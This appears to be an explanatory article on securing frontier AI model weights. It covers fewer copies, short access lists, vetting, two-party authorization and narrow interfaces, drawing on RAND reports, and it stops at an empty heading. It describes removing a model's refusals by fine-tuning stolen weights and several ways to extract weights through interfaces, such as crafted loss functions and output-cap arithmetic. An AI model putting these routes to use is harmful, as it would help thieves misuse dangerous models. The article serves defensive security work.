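# Reducing the number of copies of AI model weights and the people with access to them

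## Model weights, their copies and the people who can read them

A trained AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is largely a file of numbers called model weights. The weights determine how the model behaves, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. A developer that wants to control who uses its model, and for what, therefore has to control the file.

One proposal for securing AI model weights is to keep fewer copies, let fewer people read them, and have researchers and engineers work through interfaces that don't expose the raw file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out a detailed version. RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, wrote it for AI companies' security teams and for policymakers. Security specialists disagree about how far the proposal should go and how much it would slow research.

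### What is in the file

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers using its weights, and produces a probability for each token (a word or part of one) that could come next. Engineers choose the architecture, meaning the order and shape of these operations, before training. Training then sets the weights by repeatedly running the model on enormous amounts of text, measuring how wrong its predictions are, and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the error.

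The size of the file depends on the number of weights, also called parameters, and the number of bits used to store each one. A model with one trillion parameters takes up 1 terabyte at 8 bits (one byte) each, 2 terabytes at 16 bits, and half a terabyte at 4 bits. RAND points out that 4-bit versions of models still perform decently, so a thief may be content with one.

A terabyte fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second. A transfer that large can stand out on a monitored network, which is one reason RAND considers weights easier to defend than other AI secrets, such as training methods. RAND's later report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that such knowledge is spread over source code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can be enough to pass some of it on. Unlike copies of an idea, copies of a terabyte file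 can in principle be counted.

### Why a stolen copy stays stolen

Producing the weights costs far more than using them. Estimates that RAND cites put the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at $78 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, while running a large model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief still needs chips to run the model and has to know or work out its architecture. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, calls these requirements "fairly small potatoes" in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

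A developer cannot undo the theft of model weights, and improving security afterwards protects only later models. Every copy of the file is as good as the original, anyone who holds one can make more, and the developer cannot find them all or switch them off. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, gives the example of a deliberate release, in which the French company Mistral AI published its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed to escape control by any one party. Stolen weights could spread the same way, and there would be no single website to remove them from.

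Nevo says in Rodriguez and Harris that whether the loss fades as newer models overtake the stolen one depends on the worry. For a country trying to keep an economic lead, a stolen model loses value with time, though the thief may have gained years. If the worry is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, it makes no difference that the developer has a better one a few months later.

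Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model with fewer restrictions than any paying customer, because the developer's safeguards are either missing from the file or can be removed. The missing ones include software that monitors what users ask, filters that block certain answers, and staff who close accounts, none of which apply when the thief runs the model on other computers. Other safeguards are part of the weights. A developer trains its model to refuse requests for help with, say, a biological weapon by giving it many such requests paired with refusals, and each example shifts the weights a little. Someone who has the file can continue the training, a form of fine-tuning, with requests paired with full answers until the model stops refusing. This needs only a small fraction of the original data and computing, since the knowledge is already in the weights and only the refusals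 have to change.

### Where the copies come from

In practice, a developer has many copies of a model's weights, where a copy is any stored or loaded instance of them. RAND considers five environments in which a model needs protection: training, research, internal deployment, public API deployment and on-premises deployment. RAND only lists these briefly, but the work done in each makes it fairly clear what copies arise there and who handles them.

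Training creates copies of the weights before the model is finished. A large run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, and some of the hardware fails during that time, so engineers have the system save the weights at intervals as checkpoints. A late checkpoint is nearly as useful to a thief as the final model. The researchers who design the run, the engineers who maintain the machines and the administrators who manage storage and backups all work with checkpoints.

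RAND uses the term "research environment" for work on large trained models, excluding experiments on small ones. Routine research in this environment adds copies of the weights. A researcher who fine-tunes the model to test an idea may save another full-size variant, and a colleague may want the earlier checkpoint for comparison. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal computations, often need the weights or the intermediate values the model produces. Much of the popular software for interpretability and debugging gives users the whole weights file.

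Internal deployment means the developer runs the model for its own staff, for instance to write code. This requires at least one serving copy, a copy loaded on machines that answer users' requests. Employees who use the model never need to see the weights, but the engineers who load it, update it and repair the service may need to.

Public deployment increases the number of serving copies. Customers use the model through an API, a programming interface that takes in text and returns text. One copy cannot serve millions of people, so the developer loads the weights onto many groups of machines, often in several data centers. RAND also counts customer fine-tuning, in which a client pays for a version adjusted to its own data, as part of public deployment. The people whose jobs involve these copies make the model run faster, keep the service online or operate the buildings, and some of them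 may work for a cloud company.

In an on-premises deployment, a customer runs the model at its own site. A bank or a government department might want this because it will not send its data to an outside company. The customer's administrators have physical access to the machines, so the developer's staff list no longer covers everyone who can get at the weights.

RAND observes that even if security is otherwise comprehensive, an attacker can still steal the weights if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

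### Reading the weights and using them

"Access to the weights" can mean full read access or access through a narrow interface, and confusing the two leads to mistaken arguments about the proposal. Full read access is permission for a person or program to read the raw weights and so, in principle, to copy them. A narrow interface, such as a public chatbot, allows use or study of the weights but returns only limited results, never the weights themselves. Nevo remarks in Rodriguez and Harris that in some sense everybody already has access to the weights of the leading models, but only by sending a question and getting an answer back.

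It is hard to establish who has full read access, because an engineer without permission to open the weights file may have permission to change the program that opens it. RAND therefore treats direct access as sensitive, along with any code that can reach the weights and any code or configuration files that affect the system's security. Limited interfaces can also expose all the weights. Even a function that returns one weight at a time can be used to copy the whole model if someone calls it enough times.

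The proposal depends heavily on RAND's claim that most uses of the weights do not require flexible read access to all of them. If that is right, a company can withdraw read permission from most of its staff without stopping their work. Otherwise, each person's loss of access will prevent some research.

### The measure in three steps

In Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo describes the measure as three steps in order: centralizing the copies of the weights, reducing the number of people who can read them, and hardening the interfaces that everyone else uses.

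Centralizing the weights means putting every copy under a system that checks who may access the weights, records each interaction and prevents simple copying, so no one keeps them on a laptop. This has to come first, because a company that does not know where its copies are cannot know how many people can read them. Nevo called it "a very basic thing", but his impression in 2024 was that AI companies were still working towards it.

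The next step is to reduce the number of people with full read access to the weights. Any of them could misuse that access, willingly or under pressure. An adversary can offer them money, threaten them, or pose as someone they would like to help. Outsiders could also take over their computers and credentials, so limiting access reduces the risk from hackers as well as insiders. Nevo supports this step with a rough calculation of how likely it is that 50 trusted employees would all resist. He also grants that the restriction causes difficulties, since model developers, infrastructure developers and interpretability researchers do in some sense need access to do their jobs.

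His solution to that difficulty is to harden the interfaces. People who lose full read access get another way to work with the weights: functions that security staff have checked in advance, a server that runs any code but releases results slowly, or an isolated room that no data leaves. Without this step, cutting the list of people with access would stop part of the company's research.

### The RAND report and its scales

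*Securing AI Model Weights* rests mainly on expert judgment. The team interviewed 32 people (31, according to the report's conclusion), including 14 who worked at companies building the most advanced models and six government specialists in information security. It listed 38 attack routes, asked experts how feasible each was for attackers of differing strength, and revised the scores over several rounds and in workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and the scores are rough averages of their opinions. Nevo counts 167 recommended security measures, and Rodriguez and Harris refer to seven top priorities that companies could carry out within about a year. The summary in RAND (2024) lists eight and describes most as feasible in that time. It marks only confidential computing as harder, which is hardware that keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the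 chip. Three of the eight are the steps described earlier.

The report sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class of the same number. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2. OC5, the most capable class, is roughly 1,000 specialists who spend years and up to $1 billion on a single operation.

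| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks for on copies and access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access for relevant groups of staff only, with a log |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights on servers only; controls on copies, or regular searches for ones that break the rules |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | A small number of central locations; narrow interfaces; caps on the number of people |
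| SL4 | OC4: standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups | Storage physically separate from the outside world; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for copies in production use |

The three steps first appear at different security levels. RAND stresses central storage at SL2 as a precondition for many other controls, but its detailed rules for that level still allow researchers to copy the weights to another server, and allow some copies to go untracked, provided every copy meets the same requirements. SL3 is the first level that requires the weights to stay in a small number of centrally managed places where employees cannot simply make another copy.

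SL3 also reduces the number of people with access to the weights and narrows the interfaces they use, to protect against insiders. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At SL3, at most 100 people may run their own code on the weights under an output limit, at most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may copy them.

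The report does not recommend a level for developers to aim for, and its authors say the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. In 2024 they also judged that SL5 was not achievable at the time. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed an SL5 design for data centers that run trained models. Its drawbacks are limited connectivity and fixed software.

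### How many people had access

The figure people quote most readily in this debate comes from Nevo's August 2024 interview with Rodriguez and Harris. He said that even at the laboratories he thought took security most seriously, "still hundreds of people have access to the weights", which he considered far too many. He presumably meant full read access, which he was discussing at the time. He named no company and did not explain how he arrived at the number. Nevo was an outside researcher whose team had interviewed staff at such companies, and his estimate is now two years old, so it should not be treated as a current count.

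*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) provides more recent but less direct evidence. It describes security assessments that reportedly placed OpenAI and Anthropic below RAND's Level 3 (SL3), where limits on people's access begin. That result would be consistent with long access lists, but a company can miss SL3 for many other reasons.

NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* describes staff complaints that anyone who could open the company's code could also see technical details of many projects. These complaints concern code and research, not the weights. OpenAI replied that the shared code repository does not contain the weights and that the most sensitive projects are in separate systems with restricted access, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele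 de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), a Romanian account of the same Reuters reporting.

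## The case for cutting access to a few dozen people

Nevo thought that hundreds of people with access to the weights was far too many, but the experts RAND interviewed did not agree on what number would be low enough. Some "strongly asserted" that weights cannot be secure unless a company aggressively reduces the number of people authorized to access them, for example to "the low tens". Others said such a reduction would be unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

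Critics may object to the reduction for different reasons. Some may think it unnecessary because another measure, such as a narrow interface, can give the same protection. Others may think it infeasible because too many jobs depend on the weights. Still others may accept the whole security gain but think the harm from slower research outweighs it. RAND's account of the dispute doesn't give the number of supporters or critics, so it is hard to say which group was larger.

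Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as access. RAND's SL3 limits range from 20 people for copying the weights to 100 for running code on them, and only the copying limit is in the low tens. SL3 would be too loose for someone who wants to limit all access to a few dozen people, but it could satisfy someone worried only about copying.

### Why loyal employees can still leak

Supporters of a short list worry that intelligence services are good at recruiting ordinary employees, and do not think that AI companies hire unusually disloyal ones. In Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo says that organizations new to the subject picture a stranger in a dark alley offering an employee millions to betray everything he believes in. In their picture, a good employee refuses.

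A competent recruiter can hide who he works for and choose a story that suits the employee's beliefs. An employee who wants the company to be more open might meet someone posing as a journalist who says he only wants to report on what the model can do. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might hear that a leak would weaken the companies' financial incentive to continue. Both employees can believe they are doing the right thing. RAND adds that the disguise protects the recruiter, because an employee who reports the approach can't identify who was behind it.

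Recruitment can also gradually turn into blackmail. The recruiter first asks for something that seems trivial, such as a single file, and later explains that handing it over was a serious offense that the employer or the FBI would want to know about. Some governments jail or torture an employee's relatives, and Nevo expects that the vast majority of employees would cooperate to prevent this. A well-resourced intelligence service can also train a strong candidate to apply for a job.

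Careful hiring does little against most of these methods, but a company can limit how many people have access that makes them worth recruiting to an attacker. Nevo calls recruitment "a numbers game" because no organization can get to every person.

### The calculation

Nevo argues that no head of a leading AI company has 50 employees who can each be trusted, with at least 98% confidence, not to steal model weights worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars. He then supposes that such a group exists and that all 50 have full read access. If each has a 98% chance of not stealing the weights, the chance that none of them does is 0.98^50, or about 36% (Nevo says 37%), so the chance that at least one does is about 64%.

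The same reasoning works for any number of people. If *n* people have access and each has a probability *p* of leaking, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that one person does not leak, and (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that none of the *n* people does.

| People with access (*n*) | Risk if *p* = 2% | Risk if *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 5% |
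| 500 | over 99.99% | 39% |

If each person has a 2% chance of causing a leak, a company that cuts its list from 500 people to 50 reduces the chance of a leak from near certainty to 64%, which is still high. If each person's chance is 0.1%, the same cut reduces the risk from 39% to 5%. The drop is about 35 percentage points in both cases, but it removes seven-eighths of the risk at 0.1% and only a little over a third at 2%. Cutting the list therefore reduces risk by a larger proportion when each person is already well vetted.

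This is because, at 2%, an average of ten people on a list of 500 would leak, and one would still leak after a cut to 50. Since nobody can recall a stolen copy, the first leak causes most of the damage, and preventing the other nine helps little. When leaks are rare, however, the formula is close to *n* times *p*, so a list one-tenth as long carries about one-tenth of the risk.

This supports both sides of the dispute between RAND's experts. At a risk of 0.1% per person, 500 people pose about the same total risk as 25 people at 2% each, around 40%. A company with extremely reliable staff could therefore give hundreds of people access and be no worse off than a company that gives access to two dozen less reliable people. But 40% is a bad result for either company, and getting the risk down to a few percent requires both a short access list and reliable people.

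### How far to trust the numbers

Nevo gives no source for the 98%, and he calls the estimate "somewhat simplistic". He says good figures are hard to find because research on human espionage is less open than research on hacking, and because both sides prefer to keep quiet about planted employees. RAND's experts gave widely varying answers about how feasible such attacks are, although they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. The table is useful for seeing how the risk changes with the number of people who have access, but not for forecasting the risk at any particular company.

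Nevo's *p* also has no stated time period, which makes a large difference. If each person has a 2% chance of leaking per year, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 50 people who keep their access for three years will leak. If the 2% covers ten years, the chance of a leak from the group in any single year is only about 10%. People who leave during the period count too, because one of them may have taken a copy.

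The formula also uses the same *p* for everyone, but employees differ. Suppose that 45 of the 50 each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and the other five, whom a recruiter could easily pressure, each have a 10% chance. The total risk is then about 44%. Removing those five reduces it to about 4%, while removing five of the others only reduces it to about 43%. Choosing the right people to remove can therefore matter far more than the number removed, and a company that cuts by job title alone may choose the wrong ones.

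The most questionable assumption is independence, meaning that one person's leaking tells you nothing about anyone else's. Nevo's 98% is an executive's degree of confidence in each employee, and if her way of judging people is poor, she is wrong about many of them at once. Say she thinks there is an 80% chance that the company's vetting works, with *p* at 0.1%, and a 20% chance that it fails, with *p* at 9.6%. Her average doubt about each person is still 2%, but the chance of at least one leak among 50 people is about 24%, well below 64%, because the leaks are concentrated in the case where vetting fails. For 500 people it is about 51%. So Nevo's figure is probably too high if the 2% mostly reflects uncertainty about the vetting, though the longer list is still clearly riskier.

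### Stolen accounts

So far *p* has covered people who decide to leak or give in to pressure. It also has to cover accounts that outsiders take over, which can happen to loyal employees. RAND attributes much insider risk to people who mean no harm but make mistakes or have poor security habits.

The risk of stolen accounts strengthens the case for a short list, because vetting does little to reduce it. Suppose that each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking deliberately and a 1% chance of losing control of an account. With 50 people, the chance of at least one leak or stolen account is about 42%. Vetting that prevented every deliberate leak would only reduce it to 39%, while cutting the list to 20 people would reduce it to about 20%. If account theft is the larger danger, a company should shorten the list before it spends more on background checks, unless it can make the accounts much harder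 to steal.

However, the risks of different accounts being stolen are even less independent than the risks of different employees being disloyal. An attacker who finds an unknown flaw in a browser that the whole company uses may be able to break into any of 50 computers about as easily as any of 500. Shortening the access list would then give little protection. Some attacks also do not go through authorized people.

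### Reviewing logs and vetting people more deeply

A short access list also makes other security measures practical. SL3 requires ongoing manual monitoring of sensitive interactions with the weights, as well as automatic alarms for unusual ones. Suppose each authorized person has 20 sensitive interactions a day and a reviewer needs one minute for each. Monitoring 500 people would then take about 167 hours a day, the work of about 20 reviewers, while monitoring 50 people would take two. Those two could also learn what each person's work normally looks like, so that an unusual request at an unusual hour stands out.

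Colleagues can also help. Nevo says there is a lot of evidence that some people around a compromised employee usually suspect something, and that much depends on whether they report it. Training 30 people who know each other to notice and report suspicious behavior seems easier than training several hundred, although friends may be reluctant to report one another.

Vetting each person costs money, so a company with fewer people to vet can look at each more closely. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI companies and wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. It proposes grading vetting by assigning every position in the company one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to the position's access to the protected models and to the systems that secure them.

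| Level | What the employee agrees to | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A standard nondisclosure agreement and monitoring | A detailed background form, periodic criminal checks, account audits |
| SenL-3 | Also reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs | The same form, with closer monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Also giving notice of travel and working under two-party authorization | Also verified interviews with the employee and with references |
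| SenL-5 (people who look after the weights) | Also special rules for their role and restrictions after they leave | Also intensive monitoring of their work on the most restricted systems |

The background form resembles the SF-86, which the US government uses for security clearances. Everyone fills it in, and the company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. The levels therefore differ mainly in how deep the checks go and how much of their private lives employees must disclose. A company could plausibly ask this of 20 people who have chosen the role and are paid accordingly. Asking 500 researchers to report their travel and foreign contacts would be expensive, and some would probably go to a competitor instead.

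It is uncertain how far such vetting can lower *p*. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited because a company may use only sources lawfully open to it. They leave open whether SL5 requires the government's help, how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, and how much monitoring is feasible in restrictive states such as California and Illinois. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* includes personnel security among the needs that a national program should address. Even government clearances have failed to stop some spies from serving for years, so a company would be unwise to assume that its own checks put it in the table's 0.1% column.

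### Requiring two people

Two-party authorization reduces dependence on any one person's honesty. An engineer who wants to copy a checkpoint to another cluster must submit a request, and a second authorized person reviews what would be copied, where to and why. The system makes the copy only if that person approves.

Thiergart and colleagues mention two ways to enforce the rule. In an approval workflow, software checks that both people have agreed. This is fairly simple, but anyone who can change the software may be able to skip the check. The other way uses cryptography to split a secret, such as the key that decrypts the weights, so that neither person's part works alone. Changing the approval software would not give a thief the missing part, though the weights still need protection once they are unlocked.

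The draft requires at least one SenL-5 employee to take part in authorizing any operation on the weights. It also requires two authorized people to be present at all times in areas where people can reach the protected systems, and anyone below SenL-5 needs an escort there.

When a theft requires two people, shortening the access list reduces the risk by a larger factor. With *p* at 0.1%, the chance that a list contains at least two leakers is about 9% for 500 people and about 0.12% for 50. That is roughly a 75-fold reduction, compared with eightfold when one leaker was enough, because 500 people can form about 100 times as many pairs as 50 can. With *p* at 2%, the risk for 50 people is still 26%, so two-party authorization does not make up for unreliable staff either.

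These figures are rough. Two leakers would also have to find each other or work for the same recruiter, which makes a theft less likely than calculated. But a thief may not need a second leaker if the second person approves requests without reading them. That is a real danger when many people have access, because requests arrive constantly and often come from strangers. When only a few people have access, requests are rarer, and the approver is more likely to know whether a colleague has any reason to move a checkpoint that day.

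The rule also means the list can't be too short. The security catalog of NIST, the US standards institute, which Thiergart and colleagues build on, suggests rotating the duty so that fixed pairs do not begin to collude. It also warns that waiting for two approvals is risky when safety requires an immediate response. A company with three authorized people could not rotate them much, and work that needs two of them would stop when one was ill and another asleep. This is a practical reason to authorize people in the low tens rather than a handful.

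### Whether a short list helps a spy

A drawback of a short list is that it helps a spy choose targets if it leaks. RAND says human intelligence operations often begin by identifying people who have access and are vulnerable or influential in some way. A spy with a leaked list of 20 names would already know who has access.

In terms of the formula, the objection is that *p* may rise as *n* falls. Suppose a spy agency divides a fixed amount of effort evenly among everyone with access. If the company cuts its list from 500 people to 50, each remaining person faces ten times as much pressure. If *p* also rises tenfold, *n* times *p* stays the same, and the company has made its research harder for almost no gain in security.

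A spy agency needs only one person who will cooperate, so it looks for the easiest target, and it has more to choose from when more people have access. If one employee in a hundred is open to recruitment, a group of 500 has about five such people, while a group of 20 has an 82% chance of having none. Broad access also makes targets easier to identify, since nearly any engineer at the company will do, and it makes planting a candidate easier because hundreds of jobs come with access.

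A company can also protect a small group better than a large one. RAND's SL5 benchmark includes proactive protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material, which is realistic for 20 people but probably not for 500. Under SL4, the company treats details of its weight security system as sensitive, and these could reasonably include the list of authorized people. That list would not be easy to keep secret, because job titles, papers and conference talks can show who works on what.

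The objection remains strong when the attacker is a state willing to threaten families. Such a state needs only a name and an address, not someone with debts or a grievance, and a shorter list may make a target easier to find. Vetting and loyalty don't help much here, but making sure that the person under threat cannot hand over the weights alone does. Nevo suggests arranging access so that no single person or small group can reach the full weights in a way that would let them take a copy.

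## The case for narrow interfaces instead of small numbers

An employee who has no way to copy the weights can't hand them to a blackmailer, however serious the threat. For this reason, supporters of narrow interfaces accept that hundreds of people may need to work with a model but want almost none of them to be able to read its weights.

When people use a model through narrow interfaces, *n* in the formula for the risk of a leak counts only those who can still copy the weights. At a 0.1% risk per person, a company with 500 people could move 480 of them to narrow interfaces and leave 20 able to copy the weights. The chance of a leak would fall from 39% to about 2%, and all 500 could still work with the model. This assumes that the interfaces prevent copying. A flaw that let users extract the weights would raise *n* back to 500, perhaps without the company noticing.

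RAND expects better interfaces to ease much of the conflict between security and productivity behind the dispute over numbers. Its SL3 benchmark bars even authorized users from reading any copy of the weights directly, and it offers three designs for the interfaces they would use. The designs, which Nevo also explains in Rodriguez and Harris, are pre-approved code, arbitrary code with a cap on its output, and a sealed room.

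### Pre-approved code

In this design, security specialists examine a function, test whether anyone could misuse it to extract the weights, and install it on the server that holds them. A researcher then sends the server the function's name and an input, and the server returns the result. Public chatbots already work this way, and Nevo imagines that a company might want 50 other functions for its own staff.

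For ordinary use of the model, RAND proposes an interface that accepts text and returns only tokens or logits (the scores a model gives to each possible next token). For fine-tuning, it proposes two functions for trusted researchers. The first takes the numbers that represent a text, runs them forward through the model and returns the output of the last layer. The researcher's own computer compares this output with the desired output and calculates gradients, which show how each number in the output should change to reduce the error. The second function takes these gradients, works backward through the model and returns gradients for the inputs. The server could presumably update the weights during this step, so the researcher would train the model without seeing them.

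Checking that a function contains no command to copy the weights isn't enough to certify it. RAND gives the example of code that runs the model with any loss function the engineer chooses and returns the loss. A loss function normally measures how wrong the model's answers are, but an engineer could write one that returns the first weight, then another that returns the second, and so on until he had the whole model.

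Attackers may also be able to work out a model's weights from its ordinary outputs, which is called model extraction. Nobody had publicly done this to an entire large model when Rodriguez and Harris spoke to Nevo in 2024, and the experts his team consulted held views ranging from trivial to mathematically impossible. Nevo thinks the best argument against its feasibility is that nobody can infer 10 trillion bits of weights from a billion bits of output. However, someone on the company's internal network may be able to send far more queries than a customer can, with less monitoring, which is a good reason to limit the total output of approved functions too.

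Pre-approved code is also inflexible. Nevo says many employees will complain if they can use only predefined code, and some complained to his team during the interviews.

### Arbitrary code with a cap on its output

The alternative for those employees is a server that runs whatever code they upload. The code can read all the weights and do any calculation on them, but the results leave through a channel that carries very little data, 100 bits per second in Nevo's example. The cap applies to all output because a program could scramble the weights so that a filter searching for them would miss them.

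Nevo argues that people can't meaningfully process more than 100 bits per second. This seems about right for text, since someone reading 250 words a minute takes in roughly 25 characters a second, which is 200 bits as plain text and perhaps 50 after compression. But at 100 bits per second, a chart saved as a 100-kilobyte picture would take over two hours to arrive. Nevo proposes sending only the data and having the researcher's computer draw the chart. Sending 200 data points of 16 bits each would take 32 seconds.

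RAND describes a server with one connection that only accepts code and data and another that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 890 bits per second. It also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 gigabyte a month. A quota suits research better than a constant rate, since a researcher can fetch one large result and then need nothing for a week. It also allows much more data than a constant 100 bits per second, which adds up to about 32 megabytes a month. RAND notes that such a system may need more development, partly to keep users from using up their whole quota by accident.

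### How long a theft would take

A model of 1 terabyte contains 8 × 10¹² bits. Through one channel of 100 bits per second, copying it would take

8 × 10¹² ÷ 100 = 8 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 2,500 years.

An attacker who controlled 1,000 such channels could take a different part of the file through each and finish in about 2.5 years. The cap therefore has to apply to the total data leaving the system, because a cap on each user fails once there are enough users or stolen accounts.

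RAND's example of a boundary cap at SL3 is 1% of the size of the weights per year, and it covers only the interface for arbitrary code. At SL4 the example is 5% per year, but it covers every continuous connection between the protected system and the outside world. Hardware, such as a cable with limited bandwidth, has to enforce the SL4 cap so that an attacker who takes over the software can't raise it.

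The thief may not need the whole file, though. A usable 4-bit version of a 16-bit model is a quarter of the size. Many leading models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parts for each answer. RAND warns that even 25% of such a model might provide dangerous capabilities. The table applies both reductions to a 1-terabyte model.

| What the thief takes | Size | One channel of 100 bits/s | 1,000 channels | Boundary cap of 1% a year | Boundary cap of 5% a year |
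|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full 16-bit file | 1 TB | 2,500 years | 2.5 years | 100 years | 20 years |
| A 4-bit version | 250 GB | 630 years | 8 months | 25 years | 5 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit version | 62.5 GB | 160 years | 2 months | 6 years | 15 months |

Because researchers may find more ways to shrink models, RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file, and preferably even smaller.

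Some of RAND's examples are too loose for a model of this size. One researcher who used the full quota every month would take out 12 gigabytes a year, more than the 10 gigabytes that a 1% cap allows for everyone combined. RAND also suggests a hard limit on the number of accounts with quotas, for example 50, which together could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the file. That would stay within 1% only if the model were at least 60 terabytes. RAND offers these figures as illustrations, so a company should work out its own from the size of its model.

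A strict cap also limits the number of people again. If a company treats its 1-terabyte model as 100 gigabytes and allows 1% of that to leave per year, all users share 1 gigabyte a year. Over 2,000 working hours, that is enough for about 11 people each receiving 100 bits per second all day, or about 110 people averaging a tenth of that. A company with a 10-terabyte model could support ten times as many. Hundreds of people can therefore share the interface if the model is large enough or most of them need little output, which seems likely for people who spend most of their day writing code.

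The number of copies matters too. RAND allows several protected systems at SL4, each with its own copy of the weights. If ten systems could each release 5% a year, an attacker inside all of them could take a different 5% from each and have half the model within a year. A company with many copies would need to divide a single yearly limit among them.

### The sealed room

Some work may require reading more of the weights than any practical cap would allow. For such work, Nevo suggests a room where people can run any code and see unlimited output, but can't take the data out. He mentions interpretability research as a possible use, but adds that experts dispute whether any of it needs such a room.

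In RAND's version, the computers in the room have no network connection to the outside, and the company disables USB, Bluetooth and every other external link. Guards or other security measures stop people from carrying storage devices in or out. RAND considers this a promising approach for the most flexible work, but says it costs more than the other designs and is harder to scale.

The room's security depends on people being unable to carry much out in their heads or on paper, which is a safe assumption. A page with 3,000 hexadecimal digits holds 12,000 bits, so writing out the 4-bit version of the model would take about 167 million pages. But a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold the full terabyte, so the room is only as secure as the search at the door. RAND expects that making sure nobody is carrying digital technology will become harder over time.

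### Four research tasks

How much work could move to these interfaces depends on how much data each task has to send out. The table gives examples for a hypothetical model with 100 layers, each producing 10,000 16-bit numbers per token.

| Output | Size | Time at 100 bits/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 test answers marked right or wrong | 10,000 bits | Under 2 minutes |
| The full text of those answers, at 2,000 characters each | 160 million bits | 18.5 days |
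| The loss at each of 10,000 training steps | 160,000 bits | 27 minutes |
| The internal activations for one token | 16 million bits | 44 hours |
| The contents of one chip's memory (80 GB) | 640 billion bits | About 200 years |

Pre-approved code can handle an evaluation run well. The server gives the model the test questions, compares its answers with a key and returns the scores. A researcher who wants to know why the model failed can ask for a sample of its answers, and 100 full answers would take a little over an hour to send with good compression. Tests of the model as an agent, which uses software tools over many steps, are harder to run this way because the company would have to put the tools on the server's side of the boundary or use up some of the allowance at every step.

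**Fine-tuning** also fits a narrow interface if the calculations stay on the server. The researcher uploads training examples, chooses an approved loss function and gets back a record of the loss. The fine-tuned model stays on the server and needs the same protection as the original. Someone testing a new loss function or training method could use the capped server instead, since the loss record is small. RAND's pair of functions for fine-tuning gives researchers more freedom but sends out far more data. In the hypothetical model, the last layer alone produces 160,000 bits per token, so training on a million tokens would release 20 gigabytes. That is twice the yearly total under a 1% cap, so this interface would have to rely on the certification for its security.

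**An interpretability study** that reads activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, fits within the limit only if the researcher changes how she works. Researchers usually save activations for many texts and analyze them later. For a million tokens, the imaginary model would produce 2 terabytes of activations, twice the size of a 1-terabyte weights file. But she could run the analysis on the server and export only the result. If she wants to find the direction in one layer that best separates true statements from false ones, the result is 10,000 numbers, which take 27 minutes to send. Open-ended exploration is less suitable, because a researcher who doesn't yet know what she is looking for may want to see hundreds of charts in an afternoon. A monthly quota would help, and a sealed room would remove the problem for people willing to work in one.

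**Debugging a training run** fits a narrow interface worst. Routine monitoring is manageable, since 1,000 measurements of 16 bits every five minutes come to about 53 bits per second. But when a run fails for an unknown reason, engineers need to inspect things nobody expected to need, and there may be no approved function for that. They may want the contents of a chip's memory, which can include the weights. They also often need administrator rights on the machines, which may let them switch off a cap that runs in software. A hardware cap outside the machines would still work. The engineers could also go to a sealed room, but thousands of expensive chips might sit idle while they got there.

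According to RAND, popular debugging and interpretability software exposes the full weights and fits none of the three designs. Some newer tools let people work on a model that runs on someone else's server. NNsight, an open-source programming library, lets researchers write code that reads or changes a model's activations, and a US research service called the National Deep Inference Fabric runs that code on models it hosts. Tinker, which Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, similarly lets users write a fine-tuning procedure while the company's servers do the calculations. These services mainly offer models whose weights are already public, so their developers had little reason to guard against theft. The services are good evidence that remote interpretability and fine-tuning are practical, but they don't show that this kind of access would stop a hostile user from extracting the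 weights.

There is little research on which kinds of access different jobs need. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) distinguishes styles of access such as sampling a model's outputs, inspecting it, fine-tuning it and modifying it. It says that evidence on the benefits and risks of each style is generally lacking, and that earlier work concentrated on public access and neglected groups such as a developer's own staff. It also suggests that developers consider interfaces that allow more uses but remain reversible, such as those for fine-tuning. A company can close an interface if it finds a flaw, but it can't take back a file of weights.

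### Stricter designs for SL4 and SL5

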